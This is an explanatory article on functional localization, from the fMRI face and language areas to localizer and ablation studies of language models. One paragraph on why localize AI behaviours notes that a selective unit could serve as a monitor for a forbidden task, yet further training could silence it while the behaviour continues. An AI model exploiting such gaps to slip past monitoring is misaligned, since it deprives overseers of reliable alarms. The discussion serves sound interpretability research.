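# Functional localization in neural networks: how components are tied to behaviours, and where the method fails

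## What does it mean to localize a function?

Functional localization is a method for finding which part of a system is involved in a particular mental function, such as recognizing a face or following a sentence. Neuroscientists developed it to study the human brain, and researchers have since applied it to language models and other artificial neural networks. Its best-known finding is the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly when a person looks at faces than when they look at objects.

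### The face area and the two steps

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus (a long fold of cortex above the cerebellum) was significantly more active for faces. The patch's exact location varies from person to person, so the researchers outlined it separately in each person and then ran several new tests on it.

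The method has two steps. First, the researcher picks a function, compares activity in two conditions, and selects the components that respond more strongly in the condition that calls for the function. Then the researcher measures how those same components respond to inputs that played no part in selecting them.

A *localizer* is a short experiment built around a pair of conditions, called the *contrast*. In the usual design, described in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), the target condition contains stimuli that require the capacity of interest, and the control condition contains closely matched stimuli that do not. A *functional region of interest* is the part of one person's brain that a localizer identifies. Its *response profile* is the set of its average responses across a range of conditions, including new ones.

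The second step is important because a difference between the responses to faces and objects has many possible causes. The patch might respond to simple features that faces happen to contain, such as a pair of dark spots side by side, or it might respond whenever someone tells similar things apart or looks at something very familiar. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) considered these explanations one at a time in *The Fusiform Face Area*, a review with the same title as the original paper. They cite an experiment with stylized two-tone faces as evidence against the simple-feature explanation. The patch responded almost twice as strongly to upright faces as to the same pictures upside down, which keep most simple features but make the face hard to see. To test whether the patch handles any fine discrimination, they had people compare pairs of faces that differed in their parts or in the spacing of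 the parts, and pairs of houses that differed in their windows and doors in the same way. They adjusted the pictures until both tasks were equally hard. The patch still responded about three times as strongly to faces as to houses.

The expertise account has been harder to rule out. Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues reported that the right face area responded more to cars than to control objects in car experts, and more to birds in bird experts. Kanwisher and Yovel counted one replication, one marginal result and one failure to replicate, and pointed out that even in the studies that found the effect, faces drew at least twice the response of any object of expertise. They attributed the remaining effect to experts paying closer attention. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, continued to defend perceptual expertise as the explanation. The twofold gap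 makes it hard to believe that ordinary expertise with cars or birds affects this area as faces do. But it doesn't explain why faces have that effect, and a lifetime of practice with them remains a possible reason.

Another problem is that nobody can show a person every possible image. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested a model of the face area. They localized the area in four people, recorded its response to 185 images, and fitted an artificial network to predict those responses. They then used the network to screen about 3.5 million images. The 5,000 with the highest predicted response all showed faces.

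One might suspect that the first step guarantees this result, since the researchers chose the region for its response to faces. They checked by repeating the procedure on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, where they selected units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects. This time 85% of the top images were not faces. So a contrast can select units whose strongest inputs lie somewhere else entirely, and only the second step will reveal it. (All of these are predicted responses. The fitted models also carry over poorly from photographs to line drawings, so the screening covers natural images only.)

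In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (2017), Kanwisher judged that the original paper mattered less for its findings than for the method it promoted. Some neuroscientists dispute whether localizing first is the right way to study a brain, and the next section covers their objections.

### The reverse order

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial networks, often work in the opposite direction. They pick a unit, collect the inputs that activate it most, and guess its function from what those inputs have in common. If the top inputs are all pictures of dogs, they call the unit a "dog detector".

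Network dissection is an automatic way to guess which concept a unit responds to. It uses a collection of images in which every pixel is labelled, for example as "head" or "window". For each unit, it marks the part of the image that drives the unit, then measures that part's overlap with each labelled concept as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, applied this to networks they had trained to predict responses in several brain regions. For the face area, the best match was "head" (the collection has no separate label for faces). The median overlap was about 0.13, and they counted anything above 0.04 as a match.

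They then trained the network again on images with no people in them. "Head" was still the best match by far, for 1,935 units compared with 2,192 before, although the median overlap fell to about 0.08. The label accurately described what excites these units, but a network that had never seen a person could learn nearly the same response from general visual patterns. It is therefore doubtful that the response comes from a mechanism built for faces.

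With the reverse order, the researcher needs no hypothesis beforehand, whereas a localizer can only find functions that somebody thought to test. But the reverse order doesn't include a task, so a list of the inputs that excite a unit shows when it is active without showing what the system is using it for. A unit that responds to question marks might help a model decide to give an answer, use a polite tone, or close a quotation. Inferring from a component's activity which function is in use is called *reverse inference*, and it needs evidence of its own.

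### What a scan records and what a transformer exposes

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the scanning method used to identify the face area, detects local increases in blood flow where the brain is active, rather than the firing of neurons. Kanwisher (2010) notes in *Functional specificity in the human brain* that researchers are still studying exactly which neural events the signal reflects, though fMRI has reproduced properties of visual cortex already established by recording from single neurons in monkeys.

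The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, and each voxel yields one signal that blends the activity of many neurons. Kanwisher and Yovel give 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres as a standard size. At that resolution, the blending made the face area appear to respond strongly to headless bodies as well. Scans with voxels of 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 millimetres, about a ninth of the volume, showed that what had seemed to be one region was two adjacent ones, one selective for faces and the other for bodies.

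A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one token's list to another's, for example from a noun to the verb that has to agree with it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately.

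A *unit* is one measured element of a system, such as a voxel in a scan or one of the numbers a network computes for each token. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for instance, searches the outputs of all the transformer layers. By that count, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer has 131,072 units. *Component* is a broader term for anything a researcher might single out, from one unit to an attention head or a large set of units.

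The second step can be the same experiment in networks and brains, since both can take images as input. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* presents the same 5,152 images, across 40 conditions, to people in a scanner and to artificial networks. The set includes conditions that separate faces and scenes from properties that tend to accompany them, such as curvature and size.

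### Active, selective, necessary, sufficient

"This component does faces" can mean at least four things, and reports of localization often shift between them. The weakest meaning is that the component is *active* while the system performs the function. Much of any brain or network is active during any task, so we learn little about a component's role from its activity alone.

*Selectivity* is how much more strongly a component responds to one class of inputs or tasks than to others. Kanwisher estimates that the face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, with signal rises of perhaps 2% and 1% over a resting baseline such as staring at a cross. She also distinguishes whether a region responds more to faces than to anything else, which is selectivity as defined here, from whether faces activate that region more than they activate other regions. Most claims in brain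 imaging are of the latter kind.

For network units, *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}|}{\text{mean}(\sigma_{in}, \sigma_{out})}$$

Here $\mu_{in}$ is the unit's average activation for the category of interest, $\mu_{out}$ is its average for the other categories, and each $\sigma$ measures how much the activations vary. A unit that averages 5 for faces and 3 for everything else scores 2 if the spread is 1, but only 0.5 if the spread is 4. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a unit whose activation drops for faces can score as high as one whose activation rises.

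A component is *necessary* if the system fails at the function without it. The standard test is *ablation*, in which researchers disable the component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and see what changes. They can do this to single units in a network, which is a large advantage over studying brains. Because any damage may hurt performance, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the effect of ablating selected units with that of ablating random ones. A component is *sufficient* if the system can still perform the function when everything else is disabled.

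Different senses of localization can pick out different units. Suppose a small network answers questions about sums and capital cities, and a researcher studies four of its units. Unit A signals that a question has ended, and without that signal the network gives no answer. Units C and D each compute sums, and either can do so alone. Unit B also responds to every sum, but nothing later in the network uses its output.

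| Disabled | Its response to sums | Its response to capitals | Sums correct | Capitals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| D | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| C and D | 5 each | 0 each | 0% | 100% |

Unit A is necessary for sums but not selective for them, so a localizer that contrasts sums with capitals would miss it. The localizer would return units B, C and D, which are perfectly selective, though none of them is necessary on its own. A researcher who ablated units one at a time might conclude that C has as little to do with arithmetic as B, and would discover the mistake only by disabling C and D together. If only A and C are left running out of the four, the network still gets every sum right. The pair is therefore sufficient, given the network outside these four units, even though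 the intact network can do without C.

The last row of the table also has a weakness. Losing C and D harms sums and spares capitals, but sums may be the more fragile skill, which any comparable damage would harm first. A *double dissociation* addresses this by requiring a second component whose loss harms capitals more than sums.

Studies of people with brain damage found a double dissociation for faces before anyone localized the face area with a scanner, or at about the same time. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognize faces, a condition called prosopagnosia, and a few of them have no discernible trouble with other objects. Kanwisher and Yovel cite a patient with the opposite pattern, known as CK, who had severe difficulty recognizing objects but recognized faces normally. This case counts against the explanation that faces are just the hardest things to recognize.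 CK had also collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart, which counts against the idea that faces and objects of expertise share one mechanism.

Evidence that the face area is necessary comes from damage near that location and from electrical stimulation, and it is less clear-cut than the evidence for selectivity. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, researchers passed current through 52 sites in the fusiform region, 24 of them face-selective, while patients looked at a face. Patients reported that the face looked distorted only when the current was real, and at some but not all of the face-selective sites. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because clinical conditions ruled out tighter controls. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in one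 patient, stimulating any of four face-selective regions lowered face-selective activity in distant ones, so a change in what a patient sees may not come from the stimulated spot alone.

No one claims that a single region is sufficient for a function. Kanwisher states that no complex mental process happens in a single area, and that seeing a face also depends on earlier visual cortex and probably on parietal and frontal regions.

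### Why localize behaviours in AI systems

People localize behaviours in AI systems for several reasons, which call for different claims. Someone who wants to *monitor* a model, say to raise an alarm when it starts on a forbidden kind of task, mainly needs a selective component. Unit B would make a good alarm for sums, though further training could stop it responding to them while C and D kept working. Someone who wants to *change* the model needs components that the behaviour depends on. Deleting B would have no effect, and deleting A would remove the arithmetic along with everything else. To *explain* how the network adds, a researcher would have to find A, C and D, work out that C and D can each compensate for the loss of the other, and establish that B plays no part, none of which a localizer can do alone.

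## Why do neuroscientists localize first, and what do critics object?

Neuroscientists localize a region before studying it mainly because its location varies slightly from brain to brain. Some dispute that this calls for a separate scan. In 2006 *NeuroImage* published three papers debating the question. *A critique of functional localisers* (Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues, 2006) attacked the practice, *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defended it, and *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* (Friston and Henson, 2006) replied to the defence.

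### The case for localizing first

Researchers who combine data from several people have to decide what counts as the same place in different brains. They usually stretch each person's scan to fit a standard brain and compare the same coordinates, but even well-known areas end up at different coordinates in different people. Primary visual cortex follows the same fold in everyone, yet its position on the standard brain varied when researchers mapped it in ten brains after death. Saxe and colleagues compare the problem to studying the Gulf Stream, which leaves the American coast at a point that can shift by a hundred kilometres. Neuroscientists can find a region by measuring its response, just as oceanographers find the current by measuring the water's temperature.

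Averaging across people at fixed coordinates mixes the face area of some with whatever lies next to it in others. In one analysis that Saxe and colleagues present, a face area defined from group data responded less to faces than areas defined individually, and tended to respond more to everything else.

Localizing first also raises *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, because it reduces the number of tests. A scan covers tens of thousands of voxels. Testing 30,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 1,500 false positives on average, even if the two conditions affected the brain identically. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.0000017 for each voxel. With only five regions, chosen in advance, the corrected threshold is 0.01, so much smaller effects can pass it. In one database, 49% of 1,705 recent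 articles reported only uncorrected results.

Localized regions also make it easier to compare results between laboratories. The extrastriate body area, for example, responds more to bodies than to objects. Saxe and two colleagues found that it also responds slightly more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. This effect was too small to detect in a whole-brain analysis of twelve people, but a laboratory in Wales found it in the same region using different pictures and a different scanner.

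Researchers can localize a region without assuming that it is a natural unit of the mind. Saxe and colleagues treat that as a question to answer afterwards. They give the example of certain frontal and parietal regions, which are easy to localize but respond during so many different tasks that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as units.

### A language localizer, step by step

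Language was a hard test for the method because the evidence conflicted. Some people with brain damage lose very specific language abilities, which suggests that the brain has specialized language regions. But imaging studies kept finding the same areas active for grammar, word meaning, music and arithmetic. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) suspected that averaging data across people was blurring distinct regions together. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, they built a localizer for language and tried it on 37 people.

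The participant lies in the scanner and silently reads text as it appears on a screen. In the target condition the text consists of sentences, such as "The dog chased the cat all day long". In the control condition it consists of pronounceable non-words, such as "Boker desh he the driles ler cice Fristy's". Both conditions involve recognizing letters and sounding out syllables, but only the sentences involve looking up word meanings and working out a structure.

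Each 24-second block contains five strings of one kind. Blocks suit a scanner because the blood-flow signal is slow and builds up when similar items follow one another. Two runs, lasting 15 to 20 minutes in total, are enough to find the regions in one person.

People may pay more attention to sentences than to non-words because sentences are more interesting. To test this, Fedorenko and colleagues ran a second version in which participants saw a word after each string and had to decide whether it had been in the string. Non-words are harder to remember, so any difference in attention should now favour the control condition. The activations still looked similar. In a third experiment, participants also listened to the strings, since a region that handles meaning should respond to both speech and print.

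The researcher then has to decide which parts of one person's activation correspond to which parts of another's. This is fairly easy for the face area, which is compact. Language activates large stretches of the left frontal and temporal lobes, and the pattern differs from person to person. EvLab's *FAQ*, a guide from Fedorenko's laboratory, explains the solution:

1. Mark the voxels in each person that respond significantly more to sentences than to non-words.
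2. Lay these maps over one another on a standard brain and count, at each voxel, how many people show the effect.
3. Use an algorithm to divide the combined map into search areas that follow its peaks.
4. Within each search area, select the voxels that respond in the individual under study.
5. Measure the response of those voxels in data that played no part in selecting them.

The last step guards against *circular analysis*, which would make the regions look more selective than they are. Fedorenko and colleagues found 13 regions, each present in at least 80% of people. These were more selective than regions defined by a group analysis of the same data. Later versions base the search areas on 220 people and select the top 10% of voxels in each area. The scan can now take as little as three and a half minutes (*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*).

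Once the regions are localized, a researcher can test their response to almost anything. For example, *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020) localized the language network and the *multiple demand system*, a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. It then measured both while people worked with code, and found that understanding code depends mainly on the multiple demand system.

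### The cells missing from the design

Friston and colleagues start from the premise that a localizer is usually part of a larger experiment that is missing some conditions. The larger experiment is a *factorial design*, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. For instance, two kinds of picture and two tasks give four combinations, or cells.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the face area's response changes when people just look at pictures instead of memorizing them. The localizer compares faces with objects during a memory task, and the main experiment then shows faces with no task. The region gives these responses, in invented percentages above a resting baseline:

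| Task | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing (localizer) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Just looking (main experiment) | 1.2 | not measured |

The response to faces fell by 0.8, and there are two very different explanations. Perhaps the region is less active for everything when people have no task. Or perhaps its preference for faces depends on the task. Statisticians call a dependence of the second kind an *interaction*, and measure it as a difference between differences. If $x$ is the missing response to objects, then

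$$\text{interaction} = (2.0 - 1.0) - (1.2 - x) = x - 0.2$$

If objects would have produced a response of 0.2, the interaction is zero and the preference for faces is unchanged. If they would have produced 1.0, the interaction is 0.8 and the preference almost disappears. The localizer and the main experiment together cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody measured the fourth cell.

The second premise is that a separate localizer can be unnecessary. An experiment that presents both faces and objects under both tasks already includes a comparison of faces with objects, averaged over the tasks. The researcher can use that comparison to find face-selective voxels, then test those voxels for an effect of task or for an interaction. Friston and Henson add that analysing all the data together is statistically more efficient than using part of it to find the region and the rest to test it.

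The third premise is that localizing can give a biased picture of the brain's organization. For example, a patch next to the face area might respond equally to faces and objects during the memory task (1.0 each), but twice as strongly to faces when people just look (2.0 against 1.0). The localizer would never select this patch, but the full design could, because the patch's preference for faces averages 0.5 across the two tasks. A researcher who measures only one region also cannot know whether the same effect occurs all over the brain. Friston and Henson think this kind of bias has affected views of the face area. They note that other parts of the occipital and temporal lobes also respond more to faces than to objects, yet non-specialists tend to believe that the face area is where the brain processes faces.

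The critics also complained that reviewers had begun to demand localizers from researchers whose questions didn't require them. Friston reported that a journal had rejected one of his papers after a reviewer made comments of this kind.

### Replies and rejoinder

Saxe and colleagues answer the worry about tunnel vision by pointing out that researchers can localize several regions, or analyse the whole brain as well. Friston and Henson reply that a whole-brain analysis amounts to every possible regional analysis, so the localizer adds nothing.

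Saxe and colleagues describe themselves as "ambivalent" about factorial designs. They accept that crossing the factors is the best way to detect an interaction, but they object to using the same data to select voxels and to estimate how strongly those voxels prefer faces. Some voxels will pass the selection partly by chance, which will inflate the estimate. Friston and Henson find this objection "remarkable", because nobody should test the effect they used for selection. They argue that researchers should test the other effects in the design, which the selection does not bias. They compare this to choosing pairs of independent numbers with a large sum, which doesn't favour either number when one is subtracted from the other.

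Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different questions. Researchers can safely select voxels by their preference for faces if they only want to know whether task matters, but they need independent data to measure the region's response profile, including how much it prefers faces. For example, in 1998 Epstein and Kanwisher localized a scene area that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. In a second experiment, they showed furnished rooms again, along with the same rooms emptied and the furniture rearranged at random. Empty rooms drew as strong a response as furnished ones, so the layout of the space was enough to explain the response. They could make this comparison because they measured the response to furnished rooms again instead of reusing the earlier measurement.

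The same remedy works for the table above. The researcher can keep the localizer and fill the fourth cell by adding objects to the main experiment. But they would still miss the neighbouring patch, so this reply weakens the first premise more than the third.

Friston and Henson dismiss the argument about statistical power as "nonsense". They argue that power depends on how much of the brain one searches, and that anyone can restrict a whole-brain analysis to a small volume and apply the milder correction. That is true, but the researcher still needs a way to choose the small volume, and a localizer is one way. Averaging the voxels in a region also reduces noise. Friston and Henson warn that the average is an unbiased estimate only if all the voxels respond alike, and Saxe and colleagues agree that this needs checking in each case.

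Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over anatomy. Some people may use one region for a task while others use a different one. A researcher who defines regions purely by their response would treat the two as the same and miss the variation. The language localizer's search areas reduce this risk by preventing voxels in distant parts of the brain from being treated as the same region, but the risk remains within a large search area.

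How much the missing cells matter depends on how much the task changes selectivity, and later experiments provide some evidence on this. In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025), Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues had people watch videos of faces, scenes, bodies, objects and letter strings while doing an unrelated, demanding listening task. The visual regions remained strongly selective, and five pilot participants who watched without the listening task showed no clear increase in selectivity. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for language. The interaction that Friston and Henson feared therefore seems modest in these regions, but it may be larger for a new localizer that has not been tested under several tasks.

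Friston and Henson also predicted that researchers would stop using functional regions of interest as scanners and statistical methods improved. Researchers were still using them nearly two decades later, when Marvi and colleagues published a faster way to find 14 of them.

### How stable are the regions?

A localizer is of little use if it selects different voxels each time it is run. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, scanned 45 volunteers twice in one session, for about eight minutes per scan. They localized one region by comparing written words with a blank baseline and another by comparing objects with scrambled pictures. Between the two scans, the peak of activation moved by an average of 7.4 mm for words and 8.3 mm for objects, or two to three voxels.

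They also measured overlap, as twice the number of voxels active in both runs divided by the sum of the numbers active in each:

$$R = \frac{2V_{12}}{V_1 + V_2}$$

If each run selects 100 voxels and they have 64 in common, $R$ is 0.64, which was roughly the average for words at the most lenient threshold. Overlap dropped to about 0.21 at the strictest threshold, although a stricter threshold would be expected to keep only the dependable voxels. At that threshold, 8 of the 45 people no longer had a word region, and 18 had no object region.

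Duncan and colleagues attribute most of the instability to shifts in the position of the activation, and think too little data may be part of the reason. Researchers who map the early visual areas typically scan for an hour or more, and get much more stable maps. Selecting a fixed share of voxels, such as the top 10%, keeps participants with weak signals in the analysis, but does not make the chosen voxels more reliable. If the researcher measures the response in separate data, however, errors in choosing voxels are more likely to make a region look less selective than to make it look selective when it is not.

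Marvi and colleagues tested whether different localizers for the same function agree. They scanned 20 people with standard localizers and with their own, which presents pictures and sounds at the same time and can locate most of the regions in 14 minutes. With about 23 minutes of data and a strict threshold, 11 of the 14 regions appeared in at least 17 people. The other three, two of the face-selective regions and one for written words, appeared in 12 to 14 people.

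They then defined each region with one localizer and measured its response in both, using separate runs to define and to measure. In all 14 regions, selectivity averaged over the two measurements did not depend on which localizer had defined the region. This is good evidence that the old and new localizers are about equally effective.

Different localizers don't select the same voxels, since two runs of one localizer overlapped significantly more than runs of different localizers did. The statistical table also contains an interaction that the paper doesn't discuss. Selectivity depended on the combination of the localizer used to define a region and the one used to measure its response. Most likely, regions looked more selective when the same localizer was used for both. If so, some of what a localizer picks up is specific to its own materials, such as moving videos or line drawings, and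 a response profile measured with those materials will slightly overstate the region's selectivity.

Localization is more reliable for language. EvLab describes individual activations as extremely stable over time. *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* (Van Kube, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that defining regions separately for each person improved reliability in 24 volunteers scanned on two days.

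### Evidence that the regions are necessary

Stable selectivity doesn't show that a region contributes to the function, but researchers have evidence that several visual regions do. In her 2010 review, Kanwisher notes that people with damage in or near the scene area have trouble taking in the layout of a place and knowing where they are. For the body area, she cites studies using transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. The stimulation impaired people's perception of body shape but not of faces or objects, so a general disturbance of vision can't explain the result. For the face area, the evidence comes from prosopagnosia and electrical stimulation.

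Evidence from brain damage and magnetic stimulation is less precise than a scan. Damage rarely covers exactly one functional region. Researchers often aim magnetic stimulation with a localizer, so an error in the localizer can misplace the pulse. In about a quarter of Duncan's volunteers the two peaks were at least 12 mm apart, so a pulse aimed at one might miss the tissue around the other. If stimulation has no effect, the region may be unnecessary or the pulse may have missed it.

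A region can also respond during a task that doesn't need it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) localized the language regions with sentences and non-words, then measured them while people judged whether events shown in sentences or pictures were plausible. The network responded to the pictures too, but the paper concluded that people can understand such events without it. This result is a reason for caution about *reverse inference*, because a researcher who saw only the activity might have decided that people understand pictures by putting them into words.

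### Is the language network one thing?

The language localizer selects several regions with a single contrast, and neuroscientists disagree about whether those regions form a single functional unit. Many earlier studies assigned them separate functions. Some tied parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus to grammar, while others tied the same parts to word meaning or the sounds of speech. Kanwisher quotes a review of the imaging literature which concluded that language areas are also involved in other kinds of thinking, so even the name "language areas" would be misleading.

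EvLab suggests that its localizer has found a "natural kind". The regions respond to both written and spoken language, across different sets of materials. A similar network also appears when people rest in the scanner, because activity in its parts rises and falls together. There is also evidence that the language regions are distinct from the multiple demand system. In the experiment by Marvi and colleagues, that system responded strongly to spoken arithmetic but barely to language, although the language tasks were at least as hard, so general mental effort doesn't explain the language regions' response.

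These findings support the idea that the regions work together. They are weaker evidence that each does the same work, since regions with different jobs could also be active at the same times. The contrast can't settle the matter either, because sentences differ from non-words in both word meaning and structure, so a region for vocabulary and a region for grammar would both respond more to sentences. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* (2020) argues that the network is driven mainly by composition, the building of larger meanings out of words.

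The list of regions has also changed. By 2020 Fedorenko's group had merged several of the original regions, leaving six search areas in the left hemisphere. Later studies from the same line of work dropped one of the six, in the angular gyrus towards the back of the brain. It had always passed the localizer contrast, but its response profile differed from the others' and its activity was only weakly correlated with theirs. The group accepts that more regions may need to be split, merged or dropped, which suggests that the list is still a working hypothesis.

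### What the method owes to cortex

Localizers work in brains partly because neighbouring cells in the cortex tend to have similar functions. Each voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If cells that respond to faces were scattered evenly among the others, every voxel would respond a little to faces and no patch would stand out, however specialized the individual cells were.

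The clustering is a matter of degree. Kanwisher describes the border between the first two visual areas as remarkably sharp, but sees no reason to expect sharp edges everywhere. She acknowledged that the face area might consist of separate patches, and higher-resolution scans have since divided it into two. The more finely a region is interwoven with its neighbours, the less its average response reveals about individual cells inside it.

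The method also relies on regions being in roughly the same place across people. If face-selective voxels lay somewhere different in everyone, a localizer could still find them, but researchers would have no good reason to call them the same region or to connect them with the damage in a patient who had never been scanned. In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit separately, so they don't need neighbouring units to behave alike. But two networks trained from different random weights may not use corresponding units for the same function, so researchers have to run a localizer on each network separately.

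## How is a localizer run on a language model?

Researchers can run a localizer on a language model by giving it two sets of texts and recording every unit's activation as it processes them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared sentences with strings of non-words in 18 models, the same contrast that Fedorenko's group uses on people. In 10 of these models, they also disabled the units the localizer selected, measured how those units respond to new texts, and tested how well the units predict activity in the human language network.

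### From texts to a score for each unit

The texts are the ones neuroscientists use: 240 sentences of 12 words, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and 240 strings of 12 non-words like "detlerence" and "ummosite". The model reads each text without being given a task, and the researchers record the activations at the output of every transformer block (layer), keeping only those at the last token. In these models, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text.

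Sentences and strings of non-words are harder to match for length when testing a language model than when testing people. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole but breaks a non-word into several pieces. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore cut every text off after 12 tokens. This makes the texts about equally long for the model, but it probably introduces another difference. Twelve tokens cover most of a sentence but perhaps only the first few non-words of a string, and the cutoff may fall in the middle of a non-word. Some units could score well because they respond to complete words, whether or not the words form a sentence.

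Each unit now has 240 activations for sentences and 240 for non-words. The next step, according to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which reuses the procedure to study grammar, is to drop the minus signs so that only the size of an activation counts. A unit that goes from −1 for non-words to −3 for sentences therefore counts as more active for sentences. A unit that is at +1 for every sentence and −1 for every string of non-words counts as equally active for both, even though it separates the two conditions perfectly.

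The researchers then compare the two sets of numbers with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages that doesn't assume the two sets are equally spread out:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of texts. Suppose a unit averages 1.0 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions. Then

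$$t = \frac{1.0 - 0.8}{\sqrt{0.25/240 + 0.25/240}} \approx \frac{0.2}{0.0456} \approx 4.4$$

If the standard deviations were 2.0, the same difference would give a $t$ of only about 1.1. A unit that favours sentences consistently can therefore score high even if its preference is small. The unit in the example responds only 25% more strongly to sentences, whereas the face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Using four times as many texts would double the unit's $t$ without making its preference any larger.

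*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures selectivity without a t-value, using the difference between a voxel's responses to sentences and to non-words, calculated separately in each participant. In a language model, a plain difference would favour the units with the largest activations. The t-value avoids this because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and the standard deviations by 20, which leaves $t$ unchanged.

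### Choosing the units

LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers of 4,096 units each, for a total of 131,072 candidates. The researchers rank these units by $t$ and select those with the highest values. In this model, 1% is about 1,310 units. Across the models in which they disabled units, 1% ranges from 368 units in Gemma-2B to 2,048 in LLaMA-2-13B.

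The 1,310 units are probably not all independent, and they could come from a much smaller number of positions in the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to the stream, so the value at a given position after layer 10 is often close to the value at the same position after layer 11. If one position responds more strongly to sentences, the localizer may select it in many layers.

Researchers also choose what percentage of units to select, and their choices vary. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones and selects the top 5% of units within each module of the network, so every module contributes, even one with no strongly selective units. *On Emergent Social World Models* ran eight localizers on 20 models, and one localizer often identified fewer than 1% of units as significantly active. Selecting the top 1% would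 then include units that hadn't passed the significance test.

Selecting the top 1% of units always returns some units, even in a network with random weights. AlKhamissi and colleagues released code for the language localizer that includes an option to run it on an untrained copy of a model. This copy can serve as a *null model*, which shows what the same selection finds in a network that has learned nothing.

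Researchers can check a selection by repeating it with different texts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, it split 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in half, ran a localizer on each half, and compared the top 1% of units. Averaged over the models, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95% across phenomena. In a control that used only the grammatical sentences, with half of them labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance. The stable selections therefore depend on the contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and don't come from a few units that rank at the top regardless of the contrast.

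By the same measure, Duncan and colleagues found an overlap of about 64% between two scans for written words, even at their most lenient threshold. The functions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a localizer can be at least as repeatable in a language model as in a brain.

### What happens when the units are set to zero

To find out whether the models need these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 10 models with the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% set to zero. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results over three draws. Some of the randomly chosen units may also have favoured sentences, which would make the two conditions more alike.

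The effect is visible in the text the models write. Each intact model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With 1% of its language-selective units disabled, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With random units disabled instead, Mistral-7B and three of the other four models shown finished the phrase correctly, while Gemma-2B ended with a "lazy lamb".

The researchers measured the damage on three sets of tests. SyntaxGym has 30 tests of grammar. BLiMP has 67, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that have a small difference that makes one unacceptable. GLUE covers broader understanding with eight tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each question, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

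Averaging their scores over the ten models and three sets of tests gives:

| Units disabled | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.25% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.8% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

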